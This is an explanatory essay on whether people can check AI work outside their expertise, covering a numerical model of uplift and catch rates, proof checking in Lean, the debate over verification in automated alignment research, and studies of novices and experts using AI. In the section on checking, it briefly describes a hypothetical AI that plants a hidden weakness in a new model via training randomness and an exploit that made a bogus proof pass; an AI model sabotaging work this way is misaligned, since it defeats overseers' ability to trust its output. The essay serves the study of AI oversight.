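# Relying on AI where you can check it least: expertise, verification and automated alignment research

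## What does it mean to rely on AI where you cannot check it?

People use AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, both for work they know well and for work they have never done before. AI may help most with unfamiliar work, but that is also where people may be least able to notice its mistakes. This problem matters particularly in AI safety, because the companies that build AI plan to give it a growing share of the research meant to keep AI safe.

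Suppose a researcher writes Python every day and studies why people leave their jobs. She has records on 2,000 employees, half of whom went through a mentoring scheme. She wants to know whether the scheme made people stay longer. Many of the employees still worked at the firm when her records ended, so she can't simply average the lengths of stay, and she has never done the kind of analysis she needs. She asks an AI agent to do it. Within a few minutes, the agent gives her a script, a chart and the finding that mentored employees left at a rate 30% lower than the others, with a small p-value.

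She can read every line of the script, which loads the right file, drops no rows and calls a well-known statistical library. But the 30% comes from Cox regression, a standard way of comparing how quickly something happens in two groups. The method assumes that the ratio between the two leaving rates stays the same over time. If mentoring holds people for six months and does nothing after that, the 30% blends two different periods and is accurate for neither. The method also assumes that people who drop out of the records early were just as likely to leave as those who remained in them. Either assumption can fail without anything in the script or the chart looking wrong. A statistician would think to test them, but she doesn't know there is anything to test.

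The case is invented, but the habit behind it is common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 1,260 social scientists for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose. Only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run the analysis themselves. Pepinsky (2026) writes in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* that such an agent will fit whatever statistical model the user names, and "if you don't tell it, it will guess, usually correctly". The researcher with the employee records cannot tell whether it guessed correctly in her case.

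### The worry in three parts

Her situation combines three claims, and each could be true or false on its own:

- Uplift, meaning the improvement a person gets from using AI, is larger on unfamiliar work.
- The catch rate, meaning the share of the AI's errors that the person notices, is lower on unfamiliar work.
- Reliance on AI therefore gathers where checking is weakest.

The claim about reliance depends on both of the other claims, that people catch fewer errors in unfamiliar work and that AI helps them more with it. If people caught errors in unfamiliar work as often as in their own field, they might still rely on AI most for unfamiliar work, but they would be no more exposed to its errors there. If AI helped no more with unfamiliar work than with familiar work, people would still check the unfamiliar work less well, but they would have no special reason to take it to an AI.

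Even if uplift is larger and the catch rate lower, the conclusion also depends on what people choose to delegate. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about how they used Claude, and they differed over whether to use it inside or outside their expertise. One engineer compared it to Google Maps. At first, the engineer had used Maps only for unfamiliar routes, and had similarly asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language the engineer didn't know, but not in Python. The same engineer now uses both tools for nearly everything. Others used Claude only within their expertise because they could verify its output there.

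Several of the engineers handed over work they knew little about only when they also thought it was simple, or they handed over work that was easy to check compared with the effort of producing it. If people followed this rule well, they could get a lot of help on unfamiliar tasks without relying on AI blindly, which would remove much of the worry. But they have to judge in advance how hard the checking will be, and they can misjudge it. The researcher with the employee records might well have thought her task met the rule, because the code was short, it ran, and she could read it.

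The engineers also raised a problem that Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that may fade as people leave the coding to Claude. If they are right, familiar work can become unfamiliar as people delegate it, and a person could end up catching few of the errors in a field she once knew well. These are the impressions of people at an AI company, speaking to their employer in August 2025 about models that are now old, so they show that delegation habits differ but are weak evidence of how common each habit is.

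### Uplift, verification and catch rate

Uplift can be greater speed, better quality or success at something the person could not have done without AI. Measuring it means comparing the work with what the person would have done without AI, which usually never happened. The researcher would have to compare her afternoon with the agent to the two weeks she might have spent with a textbook, or to the paper she might have dropped. She also judges the results herself, so she counts any error she misses as a success. The apparent gain, which is uplift as she sees it, can therefore be larger than the true gain, which counts unnoticed errors as losses.

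Verification means finding out whether an output is correct, which can be done by judgement or by tests, experiments and proofs. People who say they "can't check" something often mean only that they can't judge it by looking. The researcher knows more than enough Python to invent records for 2,000 employees with a mentoring effect she has chosen, run the AI's script on them and see whether it recovers that effect. So people can sometimes check work that is unfamiliar to them. But her simulation would expose the flaw only if she made the effect fade after six months, and to think of that she would already need some idea of what the method assumes.

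A person's catch rate is the share of an AI's errors that she notices, so someone who notices three of ten errors has a catch rate of 30%. It is hard for her to measure her own catch rate because she cannot count the errors she missed. To do so, she has to plant errors deliberately or know the right answers beforehand. The AI's work can be good even when her catch rate is low. If the AI rarely errs on a type of task, a person who would catch none of its errors may still benefit from using it, though she cannot tell how often it errs.

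Someone who knows the subject can still miss errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Suppose a statistician reviews the employee study at the end of a long day, sees a tidy chart and approves it without testing either assumption. She had the knowledge and didn't use it, whereas the researcher might have gone over the script for hours and found nothing. Both overrelied on the AI, meaning they accepted a wrong output, but they need different remedies. More time or a firm reminder to check could help the statistician. The researcher needs knowledge she lacks, or a way of checking that doesn't require it.

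### Expertise and familiarity

Discussions of this worry often fail to separate two comparisons, one between an expert and a novice, and one between a task a person knows well and a task the same person hardly knows. Here, expertise means how skilled a person is in a field compared with other people, and familiarity means how well a person knows a particular task.

A person can be familiar with a task without having expertise in the field, and vice versa. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, gives two examples. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert at the task if they tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the case it mishandles at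 the end of the month. Anthropic calls what it rates "expertise", but stresses that the rating belongs to the task and has little to do with job title, which makes it close to familiarity.

The two are worth keeping apart because a novice differs from an expert in more than familiarity with the task. The senior engineer who is new to Rust still knows from long experience how software fails, has a habit of writing tests and can sense when an answer is too neat. A student in a first programming course may know just as little Rust but has none of these advantages. So if AI helps students more than senior engineers, it doesn't follow that it helps a senior engineer more with Rust than with the language she uses daily. Likewise, students might miss many of the AI's errors while the engineer, though equally new to Rust, still catches most of them.

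The comparisons also need different experiments. To compare experts with novices, a researcher gives both groups the same tasks, randomly assigns who may use AI, and checks whether the effect of AI differs between the groups. To study familiarity, the researcher has to test the same people on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, again with and without AI. That is more difficult to arrange, partly because the unfamiliar tasks may also be harder in themselves.

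The most relevant comparison for handing research over to AI is between familiar and unfamiliar work. The people checking the AI's work would be specialists with years of practice, so it would be useful to know how well they check work that is further from what they have practised.

### Alignment research, and why laboratories want AI to do it

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems safe and faithful to human intent. It concerns what a system is disposed to do more than how much it knows, and a very capable system can be badly aligned. One researcher might build an honesty evaluation, a set of situations that test whether a model states what it has reason to believe, even when a false answer would serve it better. Another might train a "model organism", a model with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden goal, to test whether a detection method finds the flaw. Someone also has to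 combine all the evidence and judge how likely it is that a system is safe to deploy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call this judgement an overall safety assessment in a UK AI Security Institute paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Some of these tasks have clear criteria for success, but others do not, especially the overall assessment.

Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems do a large part of the work, from running experiments to choosing research directions. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team whose stated goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the team's leaders argued that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the methods of the time would not work on those systems.

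The more pressing argument now is about speed. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps to build more capable AI. In the other, people use capable AI safely to get better at making the next systems safe. If fast, plentiful AI labour drives the first loop while safety work still depends on scarce, slower human labour, safety work runs out of time, unless it needs very little labour or developers hold back. Transformer estimates that only about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025.

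AI is already speeding up the research that makes AI more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. By its estimate, the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The doubling is a rough figure. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

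A doubling of progress may also understate how far AI has sped up the researchers themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, the rate of discovery varies with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten times, because the easy ideas are found first, but she calls this very uncertain. Even a fourfold increase would leave a safety team working without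 AI far behind.

OpenAI makes a similar case about its own research. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One reason it gives is that a system that can do AI research can also do alignment research. It adds that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

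Bowkis and colleagues sketch how such a programme might run. AI agents begin with the empirical work of writing code, running experiments and designing evaluations. Together with human researchers, they gather evidence on whether the next, more capable agent is safe. If the assessment is good enough, the laboratory deploys that agent, which then joins the work on its own successor, and people delegate a little more at each round. Carlsmith points out that people need not delegate everything, because they could go on evaluating research that AI produces at or above the level of top human experts. But much would then depend on how well they evaluate it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that if AI can easily try out many ideas, the bottleneck in alignment research may shift from proposing ideas to making sure that the results deserve confidence.

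If the researcher with the employee records publishes a wrong result, a reviewer or a later study may still correct it. But a laboratory that accepts a wrong safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, and the harm could be catastrophic.

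## Why might the largest gain and the weakest checking fall on the same work?

Much of the knowledge that lets a person do a task also lets her judge whether someone else has done it well. A statistician analysing the 2,000 employee records would ask whether the effect of mentoring fades and why some people drop out of the records early, and she would ask the same questions about a colleague's analysis. The researcher who doesn't know to ask them would probably go wrong on her own, so a competent AI could help her a lot. But she would also miss many of the AI's mistakes, because she wouldn't know to ask those questions about its work either.

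With Python, by contrast, she would usually get the script right without help, so AI can add little. It may even slow her down, since METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers more on tasks they knew well. She would also notice a wrong line quickly.

Being able to do a task and being able to judge the result are partly separate skills. Most people can tell a good phone from a bad one, though very few could build either. Skill at a task also doesn't guarantee skill at catching an AI's errors in it. Sutter, in *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output*, argues that experts learn to spot errors by reading other people's work, and that AI errors look different. For example, an AI may invent a citation with plausible authors, a real-sounding journal and a date that fits, and an expert may trust it as she would trust a competent junior colleague. Sutter doesn't measure this,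 but if he is right, experts will miss some AI errors even in their own field.

### A small model

The harm from weak checking depends on how often the AI errs and how much damage a missed error does. A simple numerical model, in which all the numbers are invented, can show how these combine.

Let b be the chance that a person gets a task right alone, p the chance that the AI gets it right, d the chance that she catches an AI error, and L the loss from an error she accepts. A correct result is worth 1 and a known failure is worth 0. When she catches an error, she discards the AI's work and does the task alone.

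With AI, she gets a correct result with probability p. With probability 1 − p the AI is wrong. She then notices a share d of the time and falls back on her own chance of success, b. The rest of the time she accepts the error and loses L. Subtracting what she would have achieved without AI gives:

True gain = p + (1 − p)(d·b − (1 − d)·L) − b

The apparent gain counts each accepted error as a correct result worth 1:

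Apparent gain = p + (1 − p)(d·b + (1 − d)) − b

The two differ by (1 − p)(1 − d)(1 + L). The first two factors multiply to give the chance of an unnoticed error, and the third is the difference between the gain of 1 she believes she has made and the loss of L she has actually made.

Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar work. On familiar work, a person succeeds alone 80% of the time and catches 90% of the AI's errors. On unfamiliar work, she succeeds alone 20% of the time and catches 30% of the AI's errors.

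| | Success alone (b) | Catch rate (d) | Apparent gain | True gain if L = 1 | True gain if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar work | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar work | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.55 | −0.39 |

When an accepted error does as much harm as a correct result does good, she gains about four times as much from AI on the unfamiliar work as on the familiar work, even after subtracting the harm from the errors she missed. She is therefore right to use AI for the unfamiliar work even though she checks it badly. When an accepted error does ten times as much harm, AI barely helps with the familiar work and does real damage on the unfamiliar work. But the apparent gain on the unfamiliar work is still 0.76, because it is calculated without L.

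With these numbers, unfamiliar work is the better place to use AI until the harm from an accepted error reaches about 5.6 times the value of a correct result. Above about 6.3 times, the researcher would do better without AI there. So whether large gains with weak checking are a problem depends on how much damage a missed error does. A mistake in the 30% figure may waste a few weeks if she uses it only to choose her next question, but it does far more damage if her firm closes other programmes to pay for mentoring.

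A more reliable AI would help. At L = 10, the unfamiliar work breaks even once the AI is right about 90% of the time, though at L = 100 it would have to be right almost 99% of the time. But the person would struggle to tell whether the AI is that reliable. On unfamiliar work she notices 30% of its errors, so she sees it fail in only 4.5% of cases and may conclude that it is right more than 95% of the time. On familiar work she sees it fail in 13.5% of cases. The AI is right 85% of the time on both, but it looks more reliable on the work she knows less about, and there she may wrongly think it has reached the 90% needed to break even.

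The model makes two important assumptions. The first is that the AI succeeds equally often on both kinds of work, although a person who doesn't know a subject may describe the task badly and get worse results. The second is that someone who fails alone knows that she has failed. This is often false, since the researcher could work through a textbook for two weeks, arrive at the same misleading 30% and believe it. If she misses 70% of her own errors too, then at L = 10 doing the unfamiliar work alone is worth −5.4 on average, and doing it with AI is worth −0.44. Using AI is then much better than working alone, but both are worse than dropping the question or giving it to a statistician. So the −0.39 in the table applies to people who would have known when to stop if they had worked alone.

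### Why experience may not correct the mistake

People usually find out when they have overrated something, as when they eat at a restaurant that is worse than they expected. But with some goods and services they never find out, and economists have studied the consequences.

In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they discover through use (described in Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after use. Medical treatment and car repairs are the usual examples. A driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part, and *On Doctors, Mechanics,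 and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that this worry continues after the customer pays the bill.

The work people get from AI falls into all of these categories. A person can inspect a finished sudoku before relying on it, and can learn whether a walking route is good by walking it. The 30% figure is closer to a credence good. If the firm expands the scheme, people will stay or leave for many other reasons, so perhaps nobody will ever learn whether the figure was right. For a statistician, though, the same analysis is more like clothing, because she knows how to inspect it. Whether work is a credence good therefore depends partly on who receives it, and it is more likely to be one when the recipient is unfamiliar with that kind of work. The researcher could go on believing in her apparent gain for years.

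*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a market in which customers cannot assess the service they need either before or after buying it. The paper finds no equilibrium without fraud, even though the suppliers compete. The result doesn't transfer directly to AI, because it concerns suppliers who profit from cheating, and an AI can be wrong without anyone trying to deceive. But a weaker version holds even without bad intent, because customers who can't notice a defect won't pay more for a product without it, so its maker has little reason to fix it.

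### When a hard task is easy to check

If a person could catch every error without knowing the subject, the problem would disappear. With d = 1, the true gain in the model is p(1 − b), which is 0.68 on the unfamiliar work however large L is. Some tasks come close to this. One example in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* is sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check.

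Mathematical proofs used to be a poor example of work that is easy to check. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, several mathematicians had been checking the proof for two months when a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair the gap, and the version he published in 1995 ran to 129 pages.

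A proof assistant can now do this checking. In Lean, the best-known one, people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The people involved wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

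Mathematicians could check whether the proof was right without reading all 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the hundred or so it returned. Buzzard had already put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, so the exercise hardly changed what mathematicians believe about Fermat, but it showed that this kind of check can handle an enormous amount of work by AI.

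The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test, because its human proof was difficult to check. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how AI agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, turned the proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They found many small errors in the published arguments and 34 noteworthy problems that they had to resolve. The most substantial problem concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses a different argument for that step from the published one. Specialists had relied on these papers for decades, so Lean caught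 more of this kind of error than they had.

Lean can show that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the statement means what she intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. This check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement is one line about whole numbers, and a tool confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. If an agent had defined a concept wrongly in the middle of the proof, either the proof would have failed or the mistake would have done no harm, because the final statement doesn't depend on that definition.

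The classification needs more care because its statement includes the list itself, which has 16 infinite families of one type, two simpler families and 26 exceptional groups. Someone who knows group theory has to confirm that the code defines all of these correctly. Checking therefore still requires familiarity with the field, but there is far less text to check.

The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes using a bug outside Lean's kernel to make a nonsensical proof look valid. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. The Lean Language Reference advises people to treat unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious and to run them through several independently written kernels.

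Little of this would help the researcher with the employee records. A formal proof could show that Cox regression gives the right answer if its assumptions hold, but not that the effect of mentoring at this firm was constant over time. She could add that assumption to the formal statement if she knew Cox regression relies on it.

### Is checking easier than doing in general?

Proofs can be much easier to check than to produce. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this makes them a rare exception or an extreme case of something common. The answer matters for automated alignment research because people can delegate it safely only if they can judge the results.

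Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, argued that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He appeals to practical experience but gives no worked example.

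Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives several examples of work that is easier to check than to do in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers judge a year's work in far less than a year. His best example comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, and on accepting the highest-rated papers 94% of the time.

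These figures show that reviewers detect something real with about a hundredth of the effort. They are weaker evidence that reviewers catch errors. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on more than 60% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, since reviewers with the same blind spot will agree on the papers it affects.

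Leike also makes an argument that doesn't depend on peer review. If people couldn't evaluate alignment research, a human who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. So anyone who thinks AI's alignment research is impossible to judge should be nearly as pessimistic about research by humans. This is a fair point, but people may know more about a human colleague's motives and methods than about an AI's.

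John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, takes the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). His best examples are things in his own house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He wouldn't have noticed such a flaw when buying because he didn't know what to look for, so the makers had no incentive to do better. Economists make the same point about credence goods, except that their version involves fraud.

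Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about one such product, the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows room air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer who stands in front of it feels only the cold air. Wentworth expects delegated alignment research to disappoint in the same way, because the people delegating it won't know what to pay attention to. He still thinks there is a significant chance that handing most of the work to AI will succeed.

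One reader replied to Wentworth that a buyer with limited time only wants things that improve her life, and it doesn't matter much if a long investigation could have found something better. In the model, household goods have a low catch rate and a small L. People are still better off buying a refrigerator even if they miss most of its defects. So Wentworth's example is good evidence that people fail to notice defects in ordinary things. It doesn't show that delegation usually leaves them worse off, because that would require the missed defects to cause large losses.

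Christiano could be right that checking work is easier than producing it, and unfamiliar work could still be dangerous to delegate. The worry about reliance is that people check unfamiliar work less well than familiar work. The researcher can read the AI's script in ten minutes, when writing it would have taken her two weeks, and still miss what is wrong with it.

Both sides can also point to computer science. Leike cites the widespread belief that P ≠ NP, which implies that a large class of problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. But NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so P ≠ NP can't show that a particular real task belongs to it. A commenter on Wentworth's essay points out that choosing the best refrigerator for oneself isn't in NP, because nobody knows how to write down the test that the right one would pass. Doing can also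 be easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

A reviewer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Good code reviewers do this all the time, and it makes delegation much safer than the worst cases suggest. But it protects them only from work they can see is unclear. As another reader of Wentworth's essay puts it, the risky outputs are the ones where the reviewer feels sure and has overlooked something. The researcher with the employee records would have had no reason to send anything back, since the script was readable and the chart was tidy.

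Checking gets harder if the work comes from a system that is trying to hide something from the reviewer. Leike grants this and describes an AI that plants a hidden weakness in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this attack would find nothing wrong with the training code. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* offers the partial answer that a bug is much easier to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. That helps if the reviewer has an assistant who can find the bug and will report it.

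Leike also leaves open how much of the advantage remains when nobody can safely test the work, which is often the case in alignment research. Normally, a person who doubts a piece of code can run it to check. If the code might contain an attack, she has to understand it before running it, and Leike suspects that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier.

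## Do people new to a field gain more from AI than its experts?

In the numerical model, people who would rarely succeed alone have the most to gain from AI. In the earliest studies of chatbots at work, less skilled workers improved more than skilled ones, as the model predicts. Later studies found exceptions, including a group of people whom the AI's advice left worse off.

### The early finding

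*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 customer support agents for a large American software company as they began using an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a slight drop in the quality of their chats. Agents with the assistant also learned the job faster, doing as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

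The study's explanation is that the assistant's suggestions reflected what the best agents tend to write, so beginners could pick up habits from it that the best agents already had. Gains also depended on the type of problem. They were largest on moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom practised but which appeared often enough in the assistant's training data for it to learn from them.

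Writing showed a similar pattern. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two short assignments typical of their own work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, on the second assignment. Those with access took 40% less time than the rest, and graders from the same occupations, who didn't know who had used AI, scored their work 18% higher. With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first assignment gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while people who had done well kept their grade and finished sooner.

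The weaker writers caught up mainly because most people with access to ChatGPT submitted its output with little or no editing. A third said they had submitted its first answer unedited. About half had edited it, but most of these spent two minutes or less, and the final texts scored no higher than ChatGPT's raw output. If everyone submits work of the same standard, those who started lowest gain the most, whether or not they can tell that the work is good.

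In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested people with much more training. They recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group in 2023 and gave some of them GPT-4. About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks in designing and launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and received grades more than 30% higher. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants in the bottom half on an earlier task improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%.

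The difference between 31% and 11% probably exaggerates how much more AI helped the weaker half. Both figures compare consultants using GPT-4 with their own results on an earlier task, which they did without it. Some consultants were in the bottom half because they did unusually badly on that task, and they would tend to do better next time even without AI. Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by comparing weak writers who had ChatGPT with equally weak writers who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same distortion in their data and found no strong sign of it. The early finding that AI helps weaker workers more therefore doesn't depend on the consultants' results.

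### When the AI was wrong

The other half of the consultants had to solve a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. They had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

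Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short training in how to prompt it. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the training helped. Both groups also spent less time on the case than the consultants without AI, by 18% without the training and 30% with it.

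These consultants were working in their own field. The firm uses similar cases in job interviews, and most of their colleagues solved this one without AI. Many of those who got the case wrong with GPT-4 therefore probably had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers picked a task on which the AI would fail. A current model might well solve this case, but people could make the same mistake on any task that is slightly too hard for the model they are using.

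The wrong answers also became more persuasive. Graders who didn't know the right brand scored each recommendation out of ten for how coherent and convincing it was. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 when the consultant had worked without AI, and using GPT-4 raised that average by 1.4 to 1.8 points. A chief executive might have found the error harder to spot in a recommendation written with AI.

### Advice that helped the strong and hurt the weak

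Someone writing a press release can hand in ChatGPT's answer unchanged, but a shop owner has to decide which advice to follow and then carry it out. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of AI advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya, running businesses from poultry farms to fast-food restaurants. Half of the owners could ask a GPT-4 assistant questions on WhatsApp, and it answered each one with three to five suggestions. The others received a standard business guide.

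On average, the AI assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while those above the median did about 15% better. The evidence is fairly strong for the loss (p = 0.007) but weaker for the gain (p = 0.07).

The first version of the study suggested that the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports instead that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can cost money without fixing what is wrong with the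 business. One stronger owner used the assistant to plan backup power for blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafe.

If this explanation is right, the weaker owners gained less because they were worse at recognising which suggestions suited their business. They may also have had less money to try the better ideas, or been less able to recover from a bad one. The study grouped owners by how well their businesses were doing, which depends on much more than the owner's judgement.

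*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer study of people working outside their field. At IG, a British financial technology company, employees from three groups outlined an article for the company's site and then wrote it, some with the company's AI tools and some without. Web analysts regularly wrote such articles. Marketing specialists did related work but didn't usually write them. Data scientists and software developers did neither.

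Without AI, the web analysts produced clearly better outlines than the other two groups. With AI, the researchers found no difference between the three. But only the marketing specialists caught up at writing the article. The data scientists and developers still wrote worse articles than the web analysts, although they had the same tools.

Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, use interviews with the participants to explain why. Bojinov also co-authored the experiment. The technologists treated the AI's draft like technical documentation and often made it worse. They removed marketing language whose purpose they didn't see, shortened articles that needed to be long to rank well in search engines, and deleted the lines that prompt a reader to act. One data scientist said, "I didn't fully understand what it was doing," and described adding "random stuff" to make the text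 sound more like marketing.

The technologists were experienced professionals, and Candelon and Bojinov describe them as highly capable with AI tools. But they lacked a sense of what a good article of this kind looks like, which the marketing specialists had even though they rarely wrote such articles. At IG, working slightly outside one's field mattered much less than working far outside it, though this evidence comes from one company and one kind of writing.

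### Novices who did worse than the model alone

The technologists' edits show a weakness that catch rates don't measure. People who can't judge an AI's work may discard what it got right as well as accept its errors. A study of biology novices suggests that discarding correct work can be a serious mistake.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of difficult computer-based tasks. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer coding or problem-solving task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several leading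 models of 2025 and compare their answers.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17% overall, and they did better with it on seven of the eight sets. Expert scores were available for four sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. The study therefore shows that AI can lift novices to expert level on some tests, but not that novices gain more than experts, because it didn't measure how much AI would have helped the experts.

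The novices also often scored lower than a model working by itself. On one set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%, so the novices must have missed at least about half of the questions that AI alone would have got right. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, but a few participants had found some of its questions posted online.

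Some of the lost answers may never have reached the novices, because they wrote poor prompts or chose a weaker model. But anyone who could recognise a right answer would have had little reason to do worse than the model, since they could have kept its right answers and replaced some of its wrong ones. Of the novices with AI, 83% tried to verify its output. Yet when novices said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Novices who deferred more to the AI also tended to score higher. They may have deferred more on questions where the AI was strong, but the correlation also fits the idea that their own judgement often made the answers worse.

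The numerical model in the previous section assumed that a person keeps every correct answer the AI gives her. On unfamiliar work, she caught 30% of the AI's errors, and her true gain was 0.55 when an accepted error did as much harm as a correct result did good. If she also rejects 30% of the AI's correct answers and uses her own work instead, her true gain drops to 0.35, which is less than the 0.50 she would get by accepting everything without checking.

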